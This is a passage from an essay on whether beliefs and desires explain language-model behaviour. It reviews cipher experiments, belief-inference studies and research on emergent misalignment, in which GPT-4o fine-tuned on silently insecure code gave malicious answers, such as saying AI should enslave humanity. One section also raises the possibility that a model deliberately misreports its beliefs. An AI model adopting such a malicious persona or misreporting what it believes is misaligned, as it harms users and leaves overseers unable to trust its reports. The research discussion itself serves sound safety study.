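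Skinner would also have disliked Piantadosi's explanation of the models' success, which is that they infer hidden structure, such as which words in a sentence belong together, because this helps them predict what comes next. Piantadosi sees training as a way of choosing between theories. He imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of the distance. She writes one equation that covers both possibilities with an adjustable number, then finds the value that best fits her measurements. He thinks fitting a network's weights chooses among a vast range of theories of language in the same way, although he accepts that we don't yet understand the chosen theory very well.

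*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) replies to an earlier version of this argument, objecting mainly to the amount of data involved. A child hears at most about ten million tokens a year, while GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on 300 billion. At that rate, a child would need 30,000 years to hear as many. Yet children of about three, most of whom know fewer than a thousand words, largely follow the grammar of the people around them. ABAI's blog, which is friendly to Skinner, has also criticised language systems for traditionally needing more text than some people encounter in a lifetime.

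Kodner and colleagues also deny that the networks are blank slates. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained several kinds of network on a few examples that fitted two different rules, one based on nested structure and the other on simple order. Transformers, the kind behind today's language models, learned the nested rule, while some other designs learned the order-based one. So a network's design influences what it learns, even if nobody intended that. Kodner and colleagues add a mathematical argument that no learner can acquire every possible kind of rule from a feasible amount of data. They say that if a network ever learns grammar from as little data as a child hears, it will be because its design narrows the possibilities, which would be a kind of innate knowledge.

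Language models train on far more words than children hear, which is a good reason to doubt that children learn as the models do. It is a weaker objection to the claim that grammar can be learned from text at all, which GPT-3 did a good deal to support. Some researchers have trained smaller networks on about as many words as a child hears, with apparent success, but Kodner and colleagues suspect that these networks often pass the grammar tests by exploiting accidental patterns. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it has to be checked for each test.

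Neither side's argument settles whether we need intentional vocabulary, because an innate bias towards nested structure isn't a belief, and Chomsky didn't explain grammar by citing what speakers want. But the dispute bears on what counts as explanation. Kodner and colleagues insist that a scientific theory must offer an explanation people can interpret as well as correct predictions. By that standard, saying that the weights produced a reply doesn't explain it, and saying that the training text contained a lot of some pattern explains it only if we can identify the pattern before seeing the reply.

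### A cipher that is easier when the message is likely

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a network trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task. They call this approach teleological because it starts from what developers trained the system to do. It is a version of Dennett's design stance.

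One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide puzzle hints and plot details. To decode it, you move each letter back 13 places, whatever the message.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and used a separate language model to replace some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of these altered sentences, except for the first and last, to produce a third, very unlikely set. They encoded all three sets in rot-13, told GPT-4 the shift, and asked it to decode them. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences exactly, but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

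To explain the prediction, they used Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

If a model decodes perfectly, only one answer fits the coded text, so the last term makes no difference. If its decoding is even slightly uncertain, likely sentences have an advantage. Suppose a sentence about building a bridge ends "of their owl", and the model's imperfect decoding gives the coded text a probability of 0.9 if the last word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own". If "own" is a thousand times more likely to end such a sentence, the odds favour "own" by about eleven to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that GPT-4's answers should look as if it did this calculation, not that it does.

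McCoy and colleagues tested this by changing one word in each of the ordinary sentences to an unlikely word with similar spelling. GPT-4 did write "own" for "owl", and it also turned "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 gave the more likely word more often than the correct one. The researchers had therefore predicted which mistakes the models would tend to make, and when.

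The prediction about common tasks also did well. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar famously used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. The results for other tasks are similar:

| Task | GPT-4 on the first version | GPT-4 on the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of several words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit), or by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
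| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers upwards, or downwards | 82% | 80% |

In the first three rows, the first version is much more common in web text than the second. The last row serves as a check. People mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

If we had relied only on the claim that GPT-4 knows how to decode shift ciphers, we would have predicted most of this wrongly. Someone who knows how to move letters back one place and three places can move them back two, and should do no worse when the message is odd. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) found a gap between knowing and doing in GPT-4o, a later model. When asked to write out a table matching each coded letter to its original before answering, GPT-4o produced correct tables. Yet with the same prompt, it decoded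 the whole text correctly only 2% of the time for ordinary English texts with a shift of 9.

A defender of the intentional stance could say instead that GPT-4 can only partly read the code and expects people to write sensible sentences, like someone reading a rain-smudged letter. This fits "own" and "big" very well, and the Bayesian argument is itself an account of what a rational reader would do with uncertain evidence. So the cipher results count against one ascription of knowledge, not all ascriptions. But we couldn't have predicted from this better description that GPT-4 would decode a shift of 3 and not a shift of 2. To predict that, we would have had to look at how often people write about each shift.

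Later researchers have mixed the two vocabularies. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked small models which shift had produced strings of random letters. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model favoured some over others, and the favourites differed between models. Cheng and colleagues call these preferences "latent prior beliefs", but make clear that the numbers they estimate summarise a model's behaviour and need not match anything stored inside it. The same finding can be stated without the word "beliefs", by saying that the model favours certain shifts.

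Training history did not predict every result. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mixture of documents from C4. That may well be true, but without a record of that text, it is the kind of explanation Dennett accused Skinner of giving, which assumes whatever history would account for the behaviour.

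### What later models do with the same kinds of task

In 2024, developers began to release models trained with rewards to write out their reasoning before answering. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's o1, an early example, owes its ability to these rewards as well as to text prediction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version of o1 the same cipher task. It did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still varied with the likelihood of the sentence, from 47% for the least likely to 92% for the most likely.

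The o1 model mostly closed the gap between common and rare tasks. It correctly formed acronyms from words' second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But it used far more reasoning tokens on these than on ordinary acronyms, so the rare version was apparently still harder for it. McCoy and colleagues also compared rot-13 with a rarer cipher that shifts letters by 12. The model did about equally well on both when the sentences were likely, but did worse on the rarer cipher when they were less likely.

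By 2026, models had become much stronger. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test in which six models were right 80.3% of the time without written reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. On one item, GPT-5.4 was wrong in all 100 attempts without reasoning and right in all 100 with it. Schneier reports in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* that five recent models broke between 65% and 86% of a benchmark set of modern encryption schemes, which have known weaknesses but are far harder to break than a shift cipher.

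When a model counts letters correctly 99% of the time, we can predict its answers well by assuming it can count letters, and knowing how common each number is on the internet adds almost nothing. However, GPT-5.4's results show that we need to specify the conditions under which it can count them.

McCoy and colleagues see o1's results as support for their approach, because developers trained o1 to predict text and also rewarded it for reasoning. An account that includes both influences should expect a mixed result. But this should also worry us a little, since we could explain any improvement by the rewards and any remaining sensitivity to likelihood by the training on text prediction. To avoid this, somebody would have to say in advance how much each kind of training will contribute. The 2023 prediction was more impressive because it ruled out more possible results.

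### Flawed code and harmful answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues found an effect of training that most people had not expected, whichever vocabulary they used. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o never gave such answers.

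Betley and colleagues then kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. After training on these examples, the model gave almost no harmful answers to the same questions.

The harmful effect may depend on the intention the examples imply. Someone who adds a security flaw to a stranger's program without mentioning it is careless at best and probably malicious, whereas someone who supplies the same flaw to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. If so, the fine-tuning makes the model write as a malicious character would, and the effect spreads beyond code because malicious people do harm in other ways too. Whether the model shares the character's intentions is a separate question.

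Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with other kinds of bad help, including wrong advice about health, law and car repair. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank. Models trained on subtly wrong advice gave harmful answers slightly more often than models trained on absurdly wrong advice. This fits the explanation by character, since an adviser who means harm would try not to be noticed. But the absurd advice also made models more likely to answer with jokes, which the researchers did not count as harmful, and this may explain some of the difference.

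The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using only rewards from a grader that gave higher scores to inaccurate replies. The model's harmful answers increased, even though a score contains far less information than an example reply. They infer that general harmfulness may be easy to bring about because the model already represents it in some form. Some of the models' written reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

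They looked for this representation in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks GPT-4o's internal activity into many components, called features. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning, and among these they found ten that strongly affected how harmful the answers were. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in all the harmful models. When they increased its activity in the original GPT-4o, the model gave harmful answers, and when they reduced it in the fine-tuned models, such answers became rarer.

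These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps to cause the answers. They are weaker evidence that the model has a character, since "toxic persona" is the researchers' label for what the feature seems to respond to. The experiment would have come out the same if they had called the feature by its number, 10. But they needed a label like this to explain what bad car advice and bank robbery have in common.

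*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located a persona-related part of a model's internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning, and compared the effects of that part with those of random parts of the same size. Its results support the idea that the fine-tuning draws on something the model had already learned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), however, most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with harmfulness, and many concerned things like conversation structure. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play did become more active in every model tested, and features for refusal and empathy became less active. Saying that a model became malicious therefore describes only a small part of what changed.

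*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. The model would then have less of a character rather than a worse one. The paper proposes training a model on harmful examples while making it preserve the differences in how characters answer a questionnaire. If the assistant still became harmful, the change in its character would not depend on that damage.

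### Whether the request explains the difference

A behaviourist can object that we don't need intentions to explain why the teaching requests made such a difference. The prompt is part of the stimulus, so Betley and colleagues gave their two models different training histories, even though the code was the same. One model learned to supply flawed code when asked for ordinary code. The other learned to supply it when asked for flawed code, and its response came to depend on words that were missing from the later questions.

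This is correct, but it doesn't explain why the first model's behaviour spread. A question about ruling the world is no more like an ordinary request for Python code than it is like a teacher's request. The behaviourist has to say which wider class of behaviour the first training strengthened. Dennett raised the same difficulty about the man who had never been robbed.

Under the loss formula, the weights change most when the model had given the training text a low probability. GPT-4o would probably have given a teacher something like the code she asked for, so those examples would have changed it little. It was much less likely to hide a flaw in code for a user who wanted working code, so the same code would have changed it more in that case. This may explain why the first model changed more, but not why it started to talk about enslaving humanity. To explain that, we need to know what else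 tends to appear in writing in which people secretly harm others. Somebody might in principle describe such writing by listing its words and phrases, but nobody has that list, so in practice we describe the writing as malicious.

The record of the fine-tuning is also a poor guide to how long the effect will last. After a model had been trained on 6,000 examples of flawed code, Wang and colleagues removed its harmful answers completely with 200 harmless examples. Anyone who only counted examples would have expected the harmful answers to persist. A behaviourist could point to the enormous amount of harmless text in the model's earlier training, and someone who favours the explanation by character could say that the model had only switched roles and was easy to switch back. Both explanations are plausible, but we couldn't have used either to predict that 200 examples would be enough, rather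 than 2,000.

Researchers have since used the effect of the request in a method called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave* (2025) deals with cases where developers' examples or scores unintentionally favour a bad habit, such as flattery, along with a good one, such as getting the answer right. The developers tell the model to show the bad habit during training, then remove the instruction when people use the model.

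The paper explains the method with a simple model of how habits carry over from one prompt to another. Suppose we measure flattery and accuracy from 0 to 1, both start at 0.1, and training pushes both to 1. Suppose also, for illustration, that half of any increase from training carries over from the training prompt to ordinary use. If the instruction alone raises flattery to 0.8, training adds only 0.2, and ordinary flattery rises by 0.1, to 0.2. The instruction doesn't affect accuracy, so training adds 0.9, and ordinary accuracy rises by 0.45, to 0.55. The language model therefore learns much more accuracy than flattery, though less accuracy than with full carry-over.

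This explanation requires only that the instruction produce the flattery before training, so that training has little left to add. The model doesn't have to understand that the developers now approve of flattery. The explanation also predicts that instructions which produce more of the bad habit will protect better, and the paper reports that they do. However, a model may refuse such an instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, and the researchers chose "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" from ten rewordings because it worked best.

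*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs* (2025) applies the method to the insecure-code examples and includes a test that helps to separate implied intention from likeness to the training prompt. During training, the researchers told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, it rarely gave harmful answers without that instruction, but readily gave them when told "You are evil". Both explanations fit this result, because the new instruction implies the same bad character and also resembles the old one.

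The researchers also tried "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code", and the model again gave harmful answers with both. Telling someone to write secure code is telling them to do a good job, so the implied intention should have made harmful answers less likely. A behaviourist can explain this result more easily, because both instructions mention writing code, which the model did throughout its harmful training.

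## Predicting sixteen answers from one inferred degree of belief

Knowing how developers trained GPT-4 helped researchers predict which ciphers it would get wrong, but we can't use that knowledge to predict whether a model will recommend a kidney test for a particular patient. If we knew how likely the model thought the patient was to be ill, we could perhaps predict its recommendation and many of its other answers about her. The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

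### From a definition of belief to a test

They start from the version of interpretationism by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025). It holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares interpretationism with dispositionalism, the view that believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true, and treats the two as differing mainly in emphasis. Both views concern what a system does, or would do in other circumstances, so neither requires finding the belief inside it.

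Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), retells Dennett's example of two robots that act like a woman called Mary. One robot's internal processes closely match hers, while the other arrives at the same actions by a different method. Dennett ascribes the same beliefs to Mary and both robots, because those beliefs predict the actions of all three equally well. A representationalist would want to examine the robots' internal processes before ascribing those beliefs to them.

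This definition leaves a lot of freedom. If a model recommends against testing a patient with obvious signs of disease, we can say that it thought she was healthy, or that it knew she was ill and wanted to save money. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues, including Wilder (2026), show that if an agent's preferences may depend on the details of each case, any pattern of choices counts as rational, even for an agent with no beliefs. They therefore let preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient is in fact ill. An agent can then care a lot about missing a sick patient, but it must care equally whether that patient is Mrs Jones or Mrs Smith. With that restriction, some patterns of choice fit no belief, so the hypothesis that a model has beliefs can fail.

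### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of case. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, with details such as age, weight and smoking, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players are trying to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about two conditions, A and B, in a social-science experiment, and the unknown is whether the average outcome was higher in A. They used 500 cases of each kind and nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

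The researchers asked each model sixteen questions about every case. Three ask how likely the unknown is, one as a number, one on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice between five ranges of probability. The other thirteen ask for a decision. One simply asks, for example, whether to screen a patient for a disease. Four give a rule, such as to screen her if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Four offer a bet, such as one that gains 4 points if she has the disease and loses 1 point if she doesn't. The last four state how bad each kind of error is, such as that failing to screen a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

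The hypothesis is that each case has a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, and that all sixteen answers depend on it. Smolin and Wilder interpret z as the model's degree of belief. Nobody observes it directly, so a statistical program infers it from some of the answers and uses it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is:

logit Pr(yes to question j | z) = α_j + β_j × logit(z)

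The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(z) is log[z ÷ (1 − z)]. The number β_j sets how sharply the answer depends on z, and α_j shifts the point at which the model switches from no to yes. The two answers are equally likely at that point, so logit(z) equals −α_j ÷ β_j there. When a question asks for a numerical probability, the formula treats the reply as varying randomly around z itself, which keeps z on the scale of an ordinary probability. The researchers estimated the α's and β's from some of the cases and tested the predictions on the fifth of the cases they had set aside.

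They required every β_j to be positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without this requirement, one number could encode any combination of answers. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can come out in 8,192 ways, so we could number the combinations and let z = 0.4127 stand for the 4,127th. That would fit any behaviour perfectly, even though z would have nothing to do with kidneys. If each answer instead switches from no to yes when z passes some threshold, z can produce at most fourteen of those combinations.

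The requirement also follows from choosing sensibly. Suppose screening does some good if the patient is ill and some harm if she is healthy. Its expected value is then z × benefit − (1 − z) × harm, which rises with z however large the benefit and the harm are.

Suppose z is 0.25 for a patient. The table gives the four versions of the decision. The researchers matched them so that anyone who cares only about the expected result should give the same answer to the rule, the bet and the question about costs.

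| Screen if the probability is at least | Gain if ill, for a loss of 1 if healthy | Expected result of the bet | Expected cost of not screening, and of screening | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | −0.25 | 0.50, 0.75 | No |
| 20% | 4 | +0.25 | 1.00, 0.75 | Yes |
| 10% | 9 | +1.50 | 2.25, 0.75 | Yes |
| 5% | 19 | +4.00 | 4.75, 0.75 | Yes |

In the second row, for example, the bet has a 25% chance of gaining 4 points and a 75% chance of losing 1, so its expected gain is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 points. We predict twelve answers from the single degree of belief of 25%, three no and nine yes.

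Real answers are less tidy, so the formula predicts probabilities. To compare the framings, Smolin and Wilder use a version in which the threshold stated or implied in the prompt, τ, appears directly:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

If α is 0 and β is 4, a model with z = 0.25 says yes 16% of the time when the threshold is 33.3%, 76% when it is 20% and 99% when it is 10%. If β is only 1, the figures are 40%, 57% and 75%. The answers then still depend on z, but much less strongly, and a single answer is weak evidence of z.

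### How well the predictions did

In the main test, the researchers inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases that received different answers. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers (R²). Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly followed general ability.

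These predictions used an α and a β the researchers estimated from earlier answers to the same question. In a harder test, they estimated one α and one β from two of the framings, such as the rules and the error costs, and predicted the answers to the third. They also estimated them from two kinds of case and predicted the third kind, so answers about patients and experiments helped predict votes in Werewolf. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, even when both the framing and the kind of case were new. The weaker models' answers became considerably harder to predict.

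For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive success achieved by inferring z from all the other answers. Asking such a model how likely a patient is to be ill therefore predicts what it will do about her almost as well as asking it all the other questions.

The researchers also compared the thresholds in the prompts with the values of z at which the models switched. GPT-5.6 Terra's switching points were close to the instructed thresholds. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B were further off, and weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent rule. This need not be irrational, since many people who willingly follow a doctor's rule dislike gambling. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities. This description fits the fact that the models' answers rise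 and fall together, but it is generous, because it lets a model give a probability, ignore it when it bets, and still count as having a belief.

### Whether the number is a belief or a response strength

A behaviourist might think z is just Skinner's response strength under a new name, since the formula contains no intentional words. The value of z is also assigned to a case rather than to a sentence about it, so it stays the same whether we call the suspected werewolf "Jamie" or "the player who speaks last".

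But in Skinner's theory, strength belongs to a particular response. "Accept the bet" and "Screen this patient" are different responses, and the theory gives no general reason to expect them to be strong for the same patients. Some of the children in Lamarre and Holland's experiment could use "on the left" to ask but not to report. To predict sixteen answers, z would have to be the strength of something they have in common other than their wording, since they share no words that matter. Each is a good answer to the extent that the patient is likely to have kidney disease, but it is hard to describe this common feature without mentioning what the answers are about.

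The transfer between framings makes the difference clearer. An observer who has never seen a model bet can predict which bets it will accept, because risking 1 to gain 4 is worthwhile when the probability of winning is above 20%. A record of how often the model followed rules about screening doesn't contain that connection between probability and betting. A behaviourist could reply that the training texts included plenty of worked examples about odds, and that is probably how the model learned to answer such questions well. But to predict its answer to a new bet, he would have to do the same calculation with the same z.

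The study is a better test of belief than of desire, because the prompts mostly supply the goals. When a prompt gives payoffs, we don't need to infer what the model wants, only check whether it follows instructions. The exception is the question that only asks whether to screen the patient, where we can infer from the switching point how the model weighs the two possible errors.

Smolin and Wilder tried two alternatives to their formula. They replaced z with two hidden numbers, in case the answers depended on something besides the belief, such as a general reluctance to act. They also replaced the straight-line relationship with a more flexible curve that still had to rise with z. Neither change detectably improved the predictions for any model. This is useful evidence that one number is enough, but both alternatives still assume the belief hypothesis in a looser form.

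The rival explanation I would most like to rule out is that the patient's profile alone predicts the answers. An older patient with high blood pressure is more likely to have kidney disease, and a competent model will tend to reflect that in all sixteen answers. Someone with a table of disease rates might predict those answers quite well without asking the model anything. Smolin and Wilder do not report a comparison with predictions based on such a table, or on a different model's answers about the same patient. If GLM-5's stated probabilities predicted GPT-5.6 Terra's bets as well as Terra's own did, we would learn much more about kidney disease than about Terra. The same problem arose with ChatGPT and Balzac's wedding, where anyone who knew the right answer could predict that ChatGPT would say "Berdychiv".

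One of their experiments partly answers this. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities depended on which passage came before. They then asked all sixteen questions after each passage. Answers generally predicted one another better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same passage than when they followed different passages about the same case. The patient's profile was identical within each case, so a table of disease rates could not explain the difference.

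This suggests that at least part of the belief belongs to an instance, though philosophers disagree about whether beliefs belong to a model, an instance or a character. Answers given after different passages still predicted one another to some extent, as we would expect if the weights that the instances share also contribute to each instance's belief.

This experiment doesn't rule out a rival explanation that appeals only to the text, and neither did the example of Balzac's wedding. After a passage that describes Jamie as suspicious, the network may just be continuing consistently. But to predict sixteen answers from the passage, we would have to judge how likely it is, according to the passage, that Jamie is a werewolf. We would then be using a number much like z and ascribing it to the passage instead of the model. A representationalist would want more than this in any case. *Interpretability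 Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four standards for counting an internal state as a belief, including that the system typically uses it in producing its output. The sixteen answers can't show which internal state, if any, meets these standards.

### Models that bet against what they had said

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that models' choices often conflict with their stated beliefs. They asked seven models questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence, partly by asking for it and partly from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. They then told the model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

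No model bet on the side its confidence favoured more than 79% of the time in any condition, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against that side more than half the time. Simple inability to bet doesn't explain this, because both GPT models chose the right side every time when the event was a fair coin toss and the market gave heads a probability of 25% or 75%.

Deferring to the market wouldn't explain this, even though the market's probability is evidence about the event and a sensible forecaster would take it into account. Suppose a model gives an event 70% and then learns that the market gives it 60%. If the model settles on 62%, it should still bet that the event will happen. It should bet the other way only if it ends up below 60%, and deferring to the market wouldn't take it there. Seeing the price may, however, have led the model to reason differently about the event.

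The bets were much more consistent with each other. Pal and colleagues gave the models two goals, maximising either the money or its logarithm, and the directions of a model's bets under the two goals correlated at about 90%. An interpretationist could therefore say that a model had a belief that its bets revealed and its stated confidence did not. The researchers consider a similar explanation, that the ways of measuring confidence miss the belief the model acts on. They also think it plausible that there is no fixed confidence to find, and suspect that both explanations are partly right.

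In another of their experiments, models could use a search tool if they were unsure of a trivia answer, but their use of it was only moderately related to their confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure when wrong answers carry a penalty. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, yet they kept answering when they would have done better to abstain. We could explain this by ascribing to the models a strong desire to answer, perhaps instilled by training, but we would need evidence of that desire in other situations to avoid inventing it to fit the result.

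At least two differences could explain why Smolin and Wilder got more encouraging results. The best models they tested are newer than any that Pal and colleagues tested, and their weaker models did show conflicts between framings. Their method is also less strict, because it lets the switching point differ from question to question. Running both experiments on the same models would show how much each difference matters.

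### What a stated probability leaves out

Yamin and colleagues looked for a subtler mismatch. Among patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of heart disease, the ones it goes on to diagnose should be ill no more often than the ones it doesn't, provided that the 30% reflects all the information the model has about whether they are ill. If the diagnosed patients are ill more often, the model's choices draw on information that its stated probability left out.

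They tested GPT-5 with a little and a lot of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical datasets, and asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. All sixteen combinations of model and dataset failed a statistical test of this condition, but most of the failures were small. Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check with z instead of the stated probability, and found a gain of less than 5%, on a different measure, for their most capable models.

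This condition isn't enough by itself. A model that reported random probabilities and made random decisions would pass, because its decisions would contain no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore also tested whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the sixteen combinations, and Llama's decisions about children with fever clearly did not. In the other six, the results were compatible with decisions staying the same or moving in the right direction.

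A model that passes both tests has only behaved like some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting what it believes. An interpretationist should find this awkward, since it assumes a belief that the tested behaviour doesn't reveal. She can say that the deception would show up in other behaviour, but then she needs to look at much more than diagnoses.

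### Coherence within and between conversations

Probabilities also have to be consistent with one another. If half of a group of patients smoke, and the chance of disease is 30% for the smokers and 10% for the others, the chance for the whole group has to be 20%. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical program did. A model could do well on the tests of choice and badly on this one, so we can sometimes use a model's stated probability to predict what it will do even if its probabilities are inconsistent, and much the same is true of people.

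*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities models give in separate conversations often violate basic rules, including extensionality, which requires the same event to have the same probability however it is described. Stronger models mostly kept to the rules within a single dialogue. This fits the idea that beliefs belong to instances, although a model may also stay consistent because it can see its earlier answers. Violating extensionality doesn't show that a system lacks beliefs. Oedipus would have given very different probabilities to marrying Jocasta and to marrying his mother because he believed they were different women.

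In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026), Chen, Jörke and colleagues measured how far models departed from Bayes' rule when they updated their probabilities on evidence presented in several ways. Some presentations led to nearly Bayesian updates. With others, the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task itself. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. When assumptions are wrong, a rule of thumb can do better than exact calculation. For example, a doctor who thinks a test is 99% reliable when it is really 80% reliable will become far too confident if she calculates perfectly. She would do better if she habitually gave test results less weight than her assumptions imply.

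An observer who assumed perfect updating would therefore mispredict some models that were doing well. Other evidence on updating is mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models shown a series of flips of a biased coin broadly followed Bayes' rule, and that their errors came mainly from their starting estimates of the coin's bias. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that, among models trained only to predict text, the larger and more capable ones updated more coherently. But in the strategic games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), updating got worse as the interaction went on.

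Smolin and Wilder largely avoid the problem by inferring z after a model has read all the evidence, so they needn't assume anything about how the model formed its belief. But each of their questions requires only a single decision. To predict what a model will do in a negotiation of fifty messages, we also have to predict how its beliefs will change, which they have not tested.

### How rational a believer has to be

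Dennett's rough principles for ascribing beliefs, as Stich quotes them, are that a system has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and needs, and does what it would be rational to do with them. Stich thinks much of Dennett's theory is close to the truth but complains of its "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality". We routinely ascribe beliefs to people who forget things, contradict themselves and reason badly, often to explain their mistakes. Stich wants a "derationalized" version of the theory that would let us ascribe beliefs in these cases.

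One example in their exchange is a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter, and he hands back 11 cents instead of 13. We might say that he believes 25 minus 12 is 11, that he has confused two coins, or that he knows the right change and miscounted. None of these explanations makes him fully rational, because a rational boy with his other beliefs would have noticed the mistake.

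Dennett replied in "Making Sense of Ourselves", also from 1981, that he had never meant rationality to require perfect consistency or drawing every conclusion that follows from one's beliefs. He accepted that our ascriptions become unstable when someone makes a mistake like the boy's, but thought they should. There may be no precise fact about what the boy believed at that moment, and to explain the error we have to leave the intentional stance and look at how he does arithmetic.

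The reply is quite convincing for GPT-4o's bets. If GPT-4o rates an event as likely and then bets against it, no single degree of belief makes both responses sensible, and it seems pointless to insist that one of them must reveal what it really thinks. We would learn more by finding out what in the betting prompt changed its answer. Stich's point is stronger when the errors are regular. If a model always needs a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow a rule, we can describe it as having a stable belief and a dislike of betting, and use both to predict its next answer.

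Smolin and Wilder's main formula is in effect derationalised in this way, since it requires only that "yes" become more likely as z rises. That may be too little to justify attributing a belief. A bathroom scale might show a weight and turn on a red light above 80 kilograms. One number predicts both outputs, but nobody thinks the scale believes anything about the person standing on it. The scale would fail the transfer tests, however, because it can't change its threshold when we tell it that a false alarm has become nine times as bad. The strongest models changed their thresholds by roughly the right amount, whether the prompt described a rule, a bet or the harm a mistake would do.

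## What is found inside models: board positions, truth directions and planned rhymes

A representationalist needs more than sixteen consistent answers about a patient, and wants to know what happens inside the network as it produces them. Researchers can investigate this far more thoroughly in a language model than in a person, because they can record every number the network computes and change any of them to see what difference it makes.

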